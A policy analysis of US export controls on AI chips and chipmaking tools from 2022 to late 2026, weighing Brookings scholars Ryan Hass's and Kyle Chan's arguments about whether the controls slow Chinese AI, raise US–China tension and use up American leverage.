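# Brookings China Center scholars on US export controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools

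## The controls and the scholars who judged them

On 7 October 2022 the United States began restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips, which companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models, and of the machines that make those chips. The restrictions are export controls, which are government rules that forbid the sale of certain goods, software or services abroad or require a licence for it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules, and has extended, relaxed and then extended them again under two presidents.

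Ryan Hass and Kyle Chan, two scholars at the John L. Thornton China Center of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, both criticize the US export controls, though to different degrees. The debate is over how much the controls slow Chinese AI, whether they raise tension and use up American leverage, and whether the United States and China can work together on AI safety while the controls last. The answers depend heavily on what the rules forbid, which has changed considerably in four years.

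### Compute, chips and chipmaking tools

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. To train one, engineers run data through it, measure how far its output is from what they wanted, adjust the numbers slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and much of it can be done at the same time, so AI labs use chips that perform thousands of operations in parallel. Using the finished model takes the same kind of arithmetic. Compute is the total computing power available for training and using models.

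A frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability of its time, needs far more compute than a single chip can supply. Companies therefore wire thousands of chips together, so performance depends on the speed of the links between chips and of the memory that feeds them, as well as the speed of each chip. Chan told a House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026) that American data centres now deploy AI chips by the hundreds of thousands, and that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion this year.

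A government can limit another country's computing power by blocking sales of finished chips or of the tools used to make them. Blocking chips has a quick effect, because a lab that wants a bigger model next year has to find the chips this year. Blocking tools takes longer, since factories go on using the machines they already own, but access to those tools determines whether the country can ever replace the missing chips with its own.

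Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, are the hardest of these tools to replace. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), whose longer wavelength prints coarser lines. The first Trump administration blocked sales of EUV machines to China, so Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC print their finest layers in several passes on DUV machines. Each extra pass adds cost and can introduce errors. Chan regards China's shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity as its main near-term bottleneck.

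### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

Before 2022, the US government mostly restricted particular companies. It put Huawei and others on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that suppliers may not send certain goods to without a licence. In 2020, it also claimed authority over chips that factories anywhere in the world made for Huawei with American technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

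The October 2022 controls restricted access across China to chips above set performance limits, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and to the tools for making advanced chips. *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes them as the most expansive export control action in decades and says they target supercomputers, advanced chip manufacturing and chips with potential military uses.

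Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, gave a broader reason for the controls. He said earlier policy had followed a "sliding scale", on which the United States needed only to stay a couple of generations ahead, but that it now had to "maintain as large a lead as possible". Hass quotes the second phrase in *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, a 2025 collection of short Brookings essays, and judges the policy against it. That standard is demanding, because every Chinese model that comes close to an American one counts against the controls. Controls meant only to keep particular chips out of weapons programmes could succeed even if Chinese AI companies prospered.

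Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, modified the two restricted chips to fit under the limits. The new versions, the A800 and H800, had a slower connection between processors, reduced from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

In October 2023 the Bureau closed that gap by switching to two new measures. The first was a chip's total processing performance, roughly its operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. The second was performance density, which divides that figure by the chip's area, so that a seller could not avoid the limit by offering several small chips in place of a large one. The revision also covered Chinese chip designers, which observers told the Congressional Research Service was meant to stop them from sending designs to factories abroad, such as those in Taiwan. Nvidia responded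 the next month with the H20, a cut-down H100 that kept fast memory and was better suited to running models than training them.

The December 2024 rules restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and equipment for advanced packaging, the step in which manufacturers join several chips into one unit. The Bureau also extended its authority over foreign-made tools that rely on American technology and added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List. These measures were meant to limit China's capacity to make its own advanced chips, whereas the H20 dispute was about what it could buy.

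Chips could still reach China through other countries. On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Its stated purpose was to keep China from obtaining compute through third countries while building a secure network of data centres abroad. The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners needed no licences. Most other countries could expect approval, up to a ceiling on total computing power, while China, Russia and North Korea could expect refusal. The rule also covered cloud services and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed American models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

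### Licences for a price

The second Trump administration also tightened chip controls at first. In spring 2025 it required Nvidia to apply for a licence to sell the H20 in China, which stopped the trade. In August it approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, on condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds.

The payment raised a legal problem. The Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, and a federal statute bars the Bureau from charging fees for export licences. The Congressional Research Service raised both as questions for Congress to examine. It also reported that some former officials objected that Washington was now bargaining with Beijing over security controls, which it had always refused to do. Supporters of looser rules argued that sales would keep Chinese companies reliant on American suppliers. The two camps now disagreed about whether it was safer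 for China to have American chips or to go without them, as well as about how strict the controls should be.

In December 2025 President Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Under the rule that followed in January 2026, the Bureau considers licence applications case by case, with a cap on volume, and the government takes 25%. On 14 January Trump also proclaimed a 25% tariff on a narrow set of advanced chips, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*. Nvidia still could not sell China its most advanced chips, the Blackwell generation and its successors.

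### Rented compute and diverted chips

Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips could still rent them, because existing rules governed the physical shipment of chips. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could lawfully buy Nvidia processors and sell time on them to customers in China. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau moved to end this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect three days later. Its stated aim is to stop foreign actors from using computing power built on American technology to threaten US national security, for instance by training models that could help develop weapons or run cyberattacks.

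Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across linked sites. An H100 has just under 16,000 units, so a data centre reaches the threshold with about 760 of them, a small cluster by the standards of frontier training. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt.

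Separately, exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the buyer is American. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese-owned designers to have AI chips made at foreign factories, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, the previous administration's attempt to control chip exports to third countries. The current administration had already dropped that attempt, but it is now restricting exports to a smaller group of third countries.

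It acted under pressure. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a week earlier after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed. The Singaporean company rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia to Chinese firms, and investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China itself.

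The Department of Justice (2026) gave the official chronology in a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case. Both departments meant the statement as a correction to a New York Times report that the Commerce inquiry had stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. Stanciuc (2026) summarises that report in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*. Trump suggested a third explanation, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China.

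Huang soon returned to his post, and on 3 December he testified to the Senate Banking Committee. Mollman and Feldman report in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) that he conceded people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to customers it thought were diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December.

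Nobody has yet said publicly how many chips reached China. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who favours strict controls, thinks that is the most important question, and faults Huang for evading it in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). McGuire also sees warning signs in the history of Megaspeed, which became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023. Washington had barred sales to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide only weeks earlier, and a change of ownership had made Megaspeed nominally Singaporean four days before the certification. The company ended that year with $5.7 million in cash and later bought chips worth billions.

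The controls still allow the sale of AI chips to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States, and CBS News found two such buyers (*2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, 2026). McGuire expects Congress to pass three bills by the end of the year. One would write the ban on Blackwell sales into law for at least 18 months, and another would end exports to China of ASML's most capable DUV machines. Without a count of the chips that the controls failed to stop, the policy is hard to judge, because it is unclear how much of China's progress came from those chips and how much came in spite of the controls.

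### The Thornton Center's scholars

Hass came to the subject from government, having served at the US embassy in Beijing and then directed China, Taiwan and Mongolia affairs on the National Security Council staff from 2013 to 2017. He has led the Center since July 2023, according to his Brookings (2025) curriculum vitae, and also holds its chair in Taiwan studies. He writes about chips largely as a diplomat would, considering what Washington could one day threaten to withhold.

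Chan studies Chinese industrial policy in AI, semiconductors, robotics, batteries and electric vehicles. According to Brookings' *Meet new fellow Kyle Chan, China technology expert*, he joined in October 2025 after holding a research post in sociology at Princeton and working for the RAND Corporation. Patricia Kim is a political scientist who works on US–China relations and speaks Mandarin and Korean. The Center's May 2026 newsletter, *Trump's trip to Beijing, the AI race, and Chinese investment*, included her guide to that month's summit between Trump and Xi Jinping.

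Under Brookings' rules, each publication represents only its authors' views, and the Center has no common position on export controls. Hass wrote in 2025 that the controls had not throttled China's progress, while Chan told Congress in April 2026 that they had helped slow Chinese AI in the near term.

Other people who write about chips for Brookings are outside the China Center. Melanie Sisson doubts that the controls can achieve much more. The programme for *Global China* (2022), a Brookings event held a week before the October 2022 controls, lists her as a fellow of the Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology. Brookings also published Lee Branstetter's policy brief *Export Controls and US-China Technology Competition in an Interdependent World* (2024), but he is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

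Hass's essay came out before the H200 decision, and Chan testified seven months before the rule on remote access, so neither was judging the controls as they stand in December 2026. However, Chan already listed smuggled chips and overseas computing among the likely reasons Chinese labs had stayed close behind.

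## Do the controls slow Chinese AI?

Hass argues against the controls partly because he doubts that the United States can control, or even heavily influence, the pace of Chinese technology. In his 2025 essay for Brookings, he wrote that the policy of keeping the largest possible lead assumes that it can. But China produces four times as many graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics each year as the United States, its government can direct immense sums to AI, and he does not expect it to accept second place.

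Hass argued that the controls had not throttled Chinese AI, which had kept advancing, and thought they might even have had the opposite effect. Chinese firms had come to depend less on American products, and the controls had set off a national campaign for self-sufficiency in chips and chipmaking tools. Critics reply that Beijing wanted this long before October 2022. Hass agrees, but says the campaign then grew larger and moved faster than it had been on course to.

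He gives no figures for that change, but Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* quotes an executive at a Chinese chip developer who said that such companies used to go to TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea by default, and had now all turned to factories in China. This is good evidence that the controls changed how Chinese firms get their chips, but weaker evidence that they helped Chinese AI. A lab that moves from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's depends less on America, but its chips are worse, and it may spend years making up the difference.

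In early 2025 DeepSeek seemed to provide the missing evidence on whether the controls slow Chinese AI. Its models performed extremely well, and it reported training them with a fraction of the compute used for some leading American models. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that a shortage of chips had pushed Chinese engineers to find efficient methods that American engineers, with plenty of them, had less reason to look for. Sisson, writing in the same collection as Hass, described the company's success as an early warning about the whole policy.

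DeepSeek is a less clear example than it seemed. It used the H800, which the original rules allowed, so its success is evidence more about those rules than about the later ones. The Brookings commentary also made its conclusion conditional on DeepSeek's cost claims, which were unconfirmed at the time. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, including in a December 2025 technical paper.

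### Chan's split verdict

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, the edited text of his April testimony, Chan (2026) said that the controls had helped slow Chinese AI in the near term by making large-scale compute harder to get, but he thought they might speed up Chinese chipmaking over the medium and long term. Chinese labs now work with two Chinese chip companies, Huawei and Cambricon, to fit software and hardware together, and he sees a closed loop forming that excludes American technology.

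Chan traces the acceleration to the first Trump administration's measures against Huawei and its ban on EUV sales, as well as to the controls of 2022 and 2023. China had already set out in 2014 to lead every major part of the chip industry by 2030, but he thinks these measures made self-sufficiency a priority across the entire supply chain. This supports Hass's view, though some of the acceleration began before October 2022.

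Chan would keep the controls. He calls them a critical tool for keeping American technology out of China's military and preserving an edge in frontier models, and says they work best when Washington uses them selectively. But he would put most of the government's effort into strengthening American AI. Data centres need electricity, and China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, so he wants faster permits and grid connections. He also suggests a national programme to give university researchers more compute, and incentives for American labs to release open models, which anyone can download and adapt and which Chinese companies now dominate.

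Chan and Hass both think that the controls spurred self-sufficiency and that Chinese AI will keep advancing anyway, and neither wants Washington to focus mainly on slowing China down. They disagree about how much a delay is worth. Hass expects the two countries to develop AI side by side, with neither likely to gain a decisive edge. Chan thinks the United States must protect its lead, and says it would hold the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to artificial general intelligence mattered. Part of the disagreement is only about what counts as slowing Chinese AI, since it can have escaped throttling, as Hass says, and still have advanced more slowly than it would have with unlimited Nvidia chips.

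### Making do with less compute

Several methods on Chan's list reduce the arithmetic a model needs. In a mixture-of-experts model, engineers divide much of the network into smaller parts, called experts, and a routing step sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them. If the router picks 8 experts out of 256, the expert layers do about a thirty-second of the work they would do with all of them running, but the model can still draw on what all 256 have learned.

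Sparse attention reduces computation in another part of the model. A standard model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. DeepSeek's design makes the full comparison only with a selection of earlier tokens, and other Chinese labs have adopted it. Low-precision formats store each number in fewer bits. A model that uses 4 bits per number takes up a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one, so it runs on fewer chips, although rounding too coarsely makes a model worse.

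These methods help Chinese labs get more from the chips they have, but American labs can use all of them too, on a much larger stock of chips. American labs are also working on their own low-precision formats.

Distillation is more contentious. A lab collects a stronger model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them, which saves some of the cost of working out how to produce such answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported large distillation campaigns, and federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distillation, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, September 2026). Chan wants to prevent such campaigns but denies that they fully explain China's progress. He says there is a limit to how much distillation can improve a model, and that Chinese labs have published real innovations that American researchers recognise.

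Chinese labs have also obtained more compute by renting it from data centres abroad, a route that the November 2026 rule now restricts, and by using smuggled chips. In June, David Feith (2026), a Hudson Institute fellow who previously ran technology policy on the National Security Council staff, gave the Senate an independent estimate of the smuggling. It put the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of about 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in China. If that is approximately right, some of China's success reflects poor enforcement, and that part is evidence against the controls only if nobody could have enforced them better.

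### How many chips China makes

As evidence that Chinese chipmaking is growing, Chan (2026) cites the research firm IDC, which found that domestic chips took 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025 and that Huawei made about half of those sales. Before 2023, Nvidia had 90% or more of the market. Chan also cites a Reuters report that Huawei expects to produce 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and a Bloomberg report that Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000 of its own chips that year.

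Market share is a poor guide to capacity, however. When Washington bars the leading seller, its rivals' share rises even if they make no more chips. Chips sold under a Chinese brand may also not be made in China. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) notes that in every known teardown, Huawei's AI chips contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies, which Huawei had stockpiled before the rules tightened.

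Chan's figures for factory output are probably too low by a factor of twelve. Citing Nikkei, he told the committee that Chinese factories aimed to increase their output of wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips, from 20,000 a year to 100,000 in one to two years. The Nikkei Asia report gives both numbers, but without the words "per year". In *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*, Tom's Hardware treats them as monthly figures, which is probably right because chipmakers usually quote capacity by the month. The planned growth is fivefold either way. Nikkei Asia's sources doubted that even a drastic increase would meet Chinese demand.

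Chan also counts a shortage of money as a separate constraint. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while he puts Microsoft's AI spending at roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone. American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and McGuire thinks this is mainly because the Chinese companies cannot get the chips to fill them. If McGuire is right, Chan's two constraints are largely one, and the controls slow Chinese AI more than Chan's account suggests.

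### The case from compute

In December 2025, McGuire compared the published product plans of Nvidia and Huawei. Nvidia's best chip was then about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and he expects it to be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Huawei's planned chips for 2026 were less powerful than their predecessor, the Ascend 910C. He suspects that SMIC is struggling to make high-performing AI chips at scale without EUV machines. Huawei hopes to compensate by making more chips, but McGuire estimates that a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would still leave it with less than half of Nvidia's computing power.

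Feith's figures for total output come from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that converts every chip into B300-equivalents, so a chip with a tenth of the performance of Nvidia's B300 counts as 0.1. In October 2025 it projected that American companies would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, and it collected estimates for Huawei that ranged from 62,000 to 160,000. Huawei would therefore produce 0.9% to 2.3% as much as the whole American industry. The other Chinese designers together made about half of Huawei's volume in 2025, and including them at the same ratio raises the range to 1.3% to 3.5%.

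Newer estimates are higher but don't change the conclusion. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, a number McGuire had used as a deliberately aggressive assumption, and will make 1.5 million in 2026. That is still less than 4% of Nvidia's compute. The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. According to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, Trump administration officials had expected Huawei to be capable of making a few million 910Cs in 2026, which reportedly helped persuade them to allow H200 sales.

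Feith also disputed the argument that controls drive self-sufficiency. He said China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, high-speed rail and drones without comparable American controls, so it would have pursued chips regardless, and that relaxing the rules would subsidise the effort. His argument counters the claim that the controls created the campaign, but not Hass's narrower claim that they made it bigger and faster.

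Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* gives a better answer. Beijing knows that Washington could restrict US chips at any time, so it will keep subsidising its own industry whether or not the rules ease for a while. On this view, Hass may be right about 2022, but lifting the controls now would not undo the effect, and keeping them still impedes Chinese AI.

### How far behind the models are

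Chinese models perform much closer to American ones than compute alone would predict. Hass cited a performance gap that had shrunk from 9.3% in 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, and called this the new normal. That figure came soon after DeepSeek's breakthrough, and later estimates have varied. Stanford's annual AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence, using its own measure, found a gap of 9% in May and 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gave a figure of around 3%.

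These percentages are hard to compare because each depends on how its test spreads out scores. A lag in months is easier to interpret. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In spring 2026, the AI testing centre at NIST, the US federal standards agency, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind.

In July the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days later the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs to question their compute advantage*. The model scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's (2026) index of general ability, against 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open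 weights leadership* that by late October an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same index.

But general scores can hide large differences. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% when British and American government institutes tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The most recent assessment, and the gloomiest for China, is Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, which reported on 27 November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind and listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the reasons. Chinese models are probably still several months behind overall, and much closer on some tasks than on others.

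### Why the two gaps differ

A country with a few per cent of its rival's chip output can stay this close partly because a lag of months corresponds to a fairly small gap in compute per model. McGuire notes that the compute for a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, which is a factor of about 2.3 over seven months (4.2 to the power of 7/12). A lab could therefore stay seven months behind with training runs a little under half the size of the leaders', even if it were only as efficient as the leaders were seven months earlier. A few well-supplied Chinese labs may manage this while the country as a whole remains severely short of chips.

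The shortage may hurt labs more in running experiments and serving customers than in benchmark scores, which do not measure how many people a company can serve. The effects are also delayed because labs train on chips they obtained earlier, including those that Nvidia sold lawfully, so a growing hardware gap could still show up in the models of 2027 and 2028.

Figures for Huawei's output also exclude the chips that China gets from abroad. The Institute for Progress projects that in 2026, with no American exports and no smuggling, the United States would acquire 31 times as much new compute as China. If smugglers diverted 4% of American production, they would bring in about 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than the 167,000 that the institute assumes all Chinese chipmakers will produce. The American advantage would then fall below 12 to 1.

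### China without the controls

Hass points to the progress China has made, while McGuire and Feith point to the chips it lacks. Deciding between them would require comparing today's China with one that had kept buying American chips freely after 2022.

The controls' effect on hardware is the easiest to estimate. Before the controls, China provided roughly a quarter of Nvidia's revenue. The Institute for Progress modelled a return to that share in 2026 through sales of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. It found that the American advantage in new compute would fall to about 4 to 1. So the controls probably deprive China of a great deal of compute, even allowing for smuggling. How much this slows Chinese AI depends on how much of the extra compute Chinese labs would have used for training, and how much better their models would have become. It also depends on whether DeepSeek and Moonshot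 would have worked as hard on efficiency if they had had more chips.

That model assumes the same Chinese chip production in every scenario, an assumption Hass disputes. Testing his claim would require estimating what Huawei and SMIC would be making now if Chinese labs had kept buying from Nvidia, Huawei had kept using TSMC, and Beijing had spent only what it already intended to. Even if they are making far more than that, the extra chips would have to replace the lost imports before the controls helped Chinese AI on balance, which is a long way off. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output, less than half the share that China used to buy.

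The decision to allow H200 sales could have partly tested the controls' effects by showing whether Chinese models improved faster and whether Huawei lost orders. But according to Feith, China had received no H200s by April 2026. He suggests that some officials in Beijing may want to force labs to use Huawei's chips, while others may be holding out for Blackwells or already getting better chips by other routes. If the first explanation is right, part of China's leadership is willing to accept slower AI progress now in return for a stronger chip industry later.

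## Do the controls raise tension and use up American leverage?

Hass also thinks the United States used up a threat it might have needed later. In his 2025 Brookings essay, he wrote that the Biden administration's controls had removed in advance a way to make aggression against a partner such as Taiwan more damaging and risky for Beijing. While Chinese companies could buy the best American AI chips, Chinese leaders considering an attack had to weigh losing them. After October 2022, they had already lost those chips, and China was working harder to do without the American AI chips it could still buy.

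### A threat kept in reserve

Hass gives this argument a single sentence and doesn't explain how the threat would have worked. It would have been effective only if China still depended on American chips when a crisis came, and he grants that Beijing was always determined to become self-sufficient. The leverage was therefore likely to shrink even without the controls. He objects that the controls made it shrink faster, which would matter a great deal in a crisis in the next few years but much less in one fifteen years away.

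Cutting off chips also works slowly, because a lab keeps the chips it already owns. If the United States sold chips freely for years while holding a cutoff in reserve as a threat, China would still have a large stock when the cutoff came, as well as any civilian or military AI systems it had built in the meantime. Hass can accept this fairly easily because he doubts that the controls slow Chinese AI much, but it is a serious drawback for anyone who agrees with McGuire that China's chip shortage is severe.

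It is also unclear how much a threat about chips would add to the other losses China would face in a war. Beijing would probably expect to lose much Western technology if it attacked Taiwan, whatever Washington had said beforehand. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, a 2023 chapter for a Hoover Institution and Asia Society report, Matthew Pottinger pointed out that even undamaged Taiwanese chip factories would struggle to produce much after an invasion, because they need Taiwanese engineers as well as daily supplies and support from companies in the United States, Japan and other democracies. But he saw no sign that this prospect frightened Beijing, and he thought chips were unlikely to be a primary factor in its decision on whether to invade.

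### Dependence on chips or on tools

Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, cares about China's dependence as much as Hass does, but wants tighter controls to prolong it. He would mainly withhold the means of making chips. He would also keep finished chips out of missiles, supercomputers and surveillance systems, but would not try to stop all chips from reaching China. He compares this to letting China buy oil while preventing it from becoming OPEC, because a China that dominated chipmaking could cut off democracies' supply.

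The chapter lists the weak points in detail. NAURA, China's largest maker of chipmaking tools, bought power supplies, vacuum systems and other parts from American, European and Japanese companies. Pottinger suggested restricting such parts and asking the Netherlands to move Chinese buyers of DUV machines to the back of the queue. He conceded that this could cost American and allied firms a lot and might slow chip technology worldwide. He also conceded that export controls usually delay a rival's progress without preventing it.

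The October 2022 controls combined the two approaches. Washington restricted tools to try to keep China dependent on foreign AI chips, but it also refused to sell China the best of those chips, so it could no longer threaten to cut them off. Hass's objection is strongest for those chips. It is weaker for the older chips used in cars, appliances and weapons, which the 2022 rules mostly left alone, and for the DUV machines that China can still buy. Washington could still threaten to cut off both, but each new restriction reduces that leverage.

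### Racing and reacting

Hass also worries that if leaders in both countries see AI only as a race, each side will treat everything the other does as a challenge, and both will become more reactive. He accuses OpenAI head Sam Altman of using the idea of a race to seek incentives and exemptions from regulation, and Sullivan of using it to justify the controls.

The idea of a race affects how far the controls go, because a government that wants the largest possible lead always has a reason to add another restriction, and the other side has to plan for that. Dropping the word "race" would not give Chinese companies any chips, however, and Beijing would still object to losing them.

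Hass hoped that President Trump could change this, because he came from outside the security establishment, did not seem to fear looking weak on China, and wanted to sell American goods. Trump has since approved the H200, as Hass might have predicted, but his administration also issued the November 2026 rule on remote access. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a 2 December analysis by Rhodium Group, calls that rule the administration's biggest move yet on technology controls.

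Sisson thinks the first controls did most of the harm to relations. In her essay for the same Brookings collection, she compared the relationship before October 2022 to a boulder rolling slowly downhill, which the controls pushed over a cliff. She expected new controls to have much less effect on relations or on Chinese AI, because Beijing had already drawn conclusions about American intentions and adjusted.

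Events soon counted against the claim about relations. In autumn 2025, the Commerce Department extended its Entity List restrictions to companies connected to those already listed, which would have added thousands more. China responded by greatly expanding its export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. Beijing may well have settled its view of American intentions by then, as Sisson says, but it had also found a much stronger way to respond.

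### How Beijing responded

China's earlier responses were milder, and its reasons for them were harder to establish. Gregory Allen of CSIS, a former Pentagon official, described three of these responses in *Time* in 2023. In the best documented one, Chinese regulators barred operators of critical infrastructure in May 2023 from buying products from Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips. The regulators cited cybersecurity, but according to Allen, Chinese diplomats privately acknowledged that the ban was retaliation for the October 2022 controls.

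China also began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two minerals used in electronics. The government did not call this a response to the controls, but Allen had no doubt that it was. The timing supports him, since Japan and the Netherlands had announced their own limits on chipmaking tools that March. China later banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, then suspended the ban until late November 2026, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). The third response is the least certain. Chinese antitrust officials were holding up mergers by American chip companies, including Intel's $5.4 billion purchase of Tower Semiconductor, but Allen cites no admission of a link to the controls.

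Allen was not alarmed by this. He explained that the Biden administration believed it had "escalation dominance", meaning that China could hurt the United States only by hurting itself more. Other countries have rare earth deposits and could replace Chinese supplies with enough money and political will, whereas China was decades behind in chipmaking tools. That may still be true over ten or twenty years, but in 2025 the United States needed Chinese rare earths immediately. In *What happened when Trump met Xi*, a Brookings collection of comments on their meeting in South Korea that October, Chan wrote that China had twice found rare earths to be its "ace of spades".

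### The chips China would not buy

Beijing has also refused chips that Washington was willing to sell, which is harder to call retaliation. After the Trump administration reopened sales of the H20 in summer 2025, Chinese authorities told AI companies not to buy it, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it. Washington later cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but *Ball game's over* (2026), a Brookings commentary from June, reported that Nvidia had not sold them any by mid-May. Trump said that China "chose not to" buy them because it wanted to develop its own.

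The commentary offers four explanations. Chinese officials may be protecting the market for domestic chips. They may fear that Washington will withdraw the H200 once their companies rely on it, as it did with the H20. They may believe Chinese labs can manage with Huawei's chips, or they may care more about spreading AI through the economy than about having the best model. None of these explanations involves a wish to punish the United States, although the fear of another withdrawal comes directly from the history of the controls.

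China has protected an industry in this way before. In the early 2000s, its authorities kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments while China UnionPay built its own network, even though merchants got worse service. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard did not process a domestic payment there until 2024. American export controls did not prompt that policy. So even without the October 2022 controls, Beijing might eventually have limited Nvidia's sales, and that would have weakened the leverage Hass wanted to keep.

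The refusals still support his main point, because the United States cannot easily threaten China with the loss of something it has decided not to buy. Chan had warned in 2025 that the controls could soon bring American chipmakers to a point of no return in China, and the June commentary concludes that they have reached it. However, Chinese companies were renting Nvidia chips abroad while their government kept Nvidia's chips out of China. When Washington moved to stop the renting in November, the Chinese foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to the state news agency Xinhua's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026). China presumably still needed that computing power, since its government objected to the rule.

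### A floor under the restrictions

In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Hass and Chan discussed what Xi might want from the meeting. Chan thought Xi might seek a "floor" under American efforts to limit Chinese AI, meaning a limit on how far the restrictions would go. The two countries would continue to compete, and China could live with existing controls on chips and tools, but Washington would not extend them into a broader policy of containment. Chan included American pressure on other countries not to use Huawei's Ascend chips among these efforts, so Xi would be seeking to protect China's AI sales abroad as well as its supplies at home.

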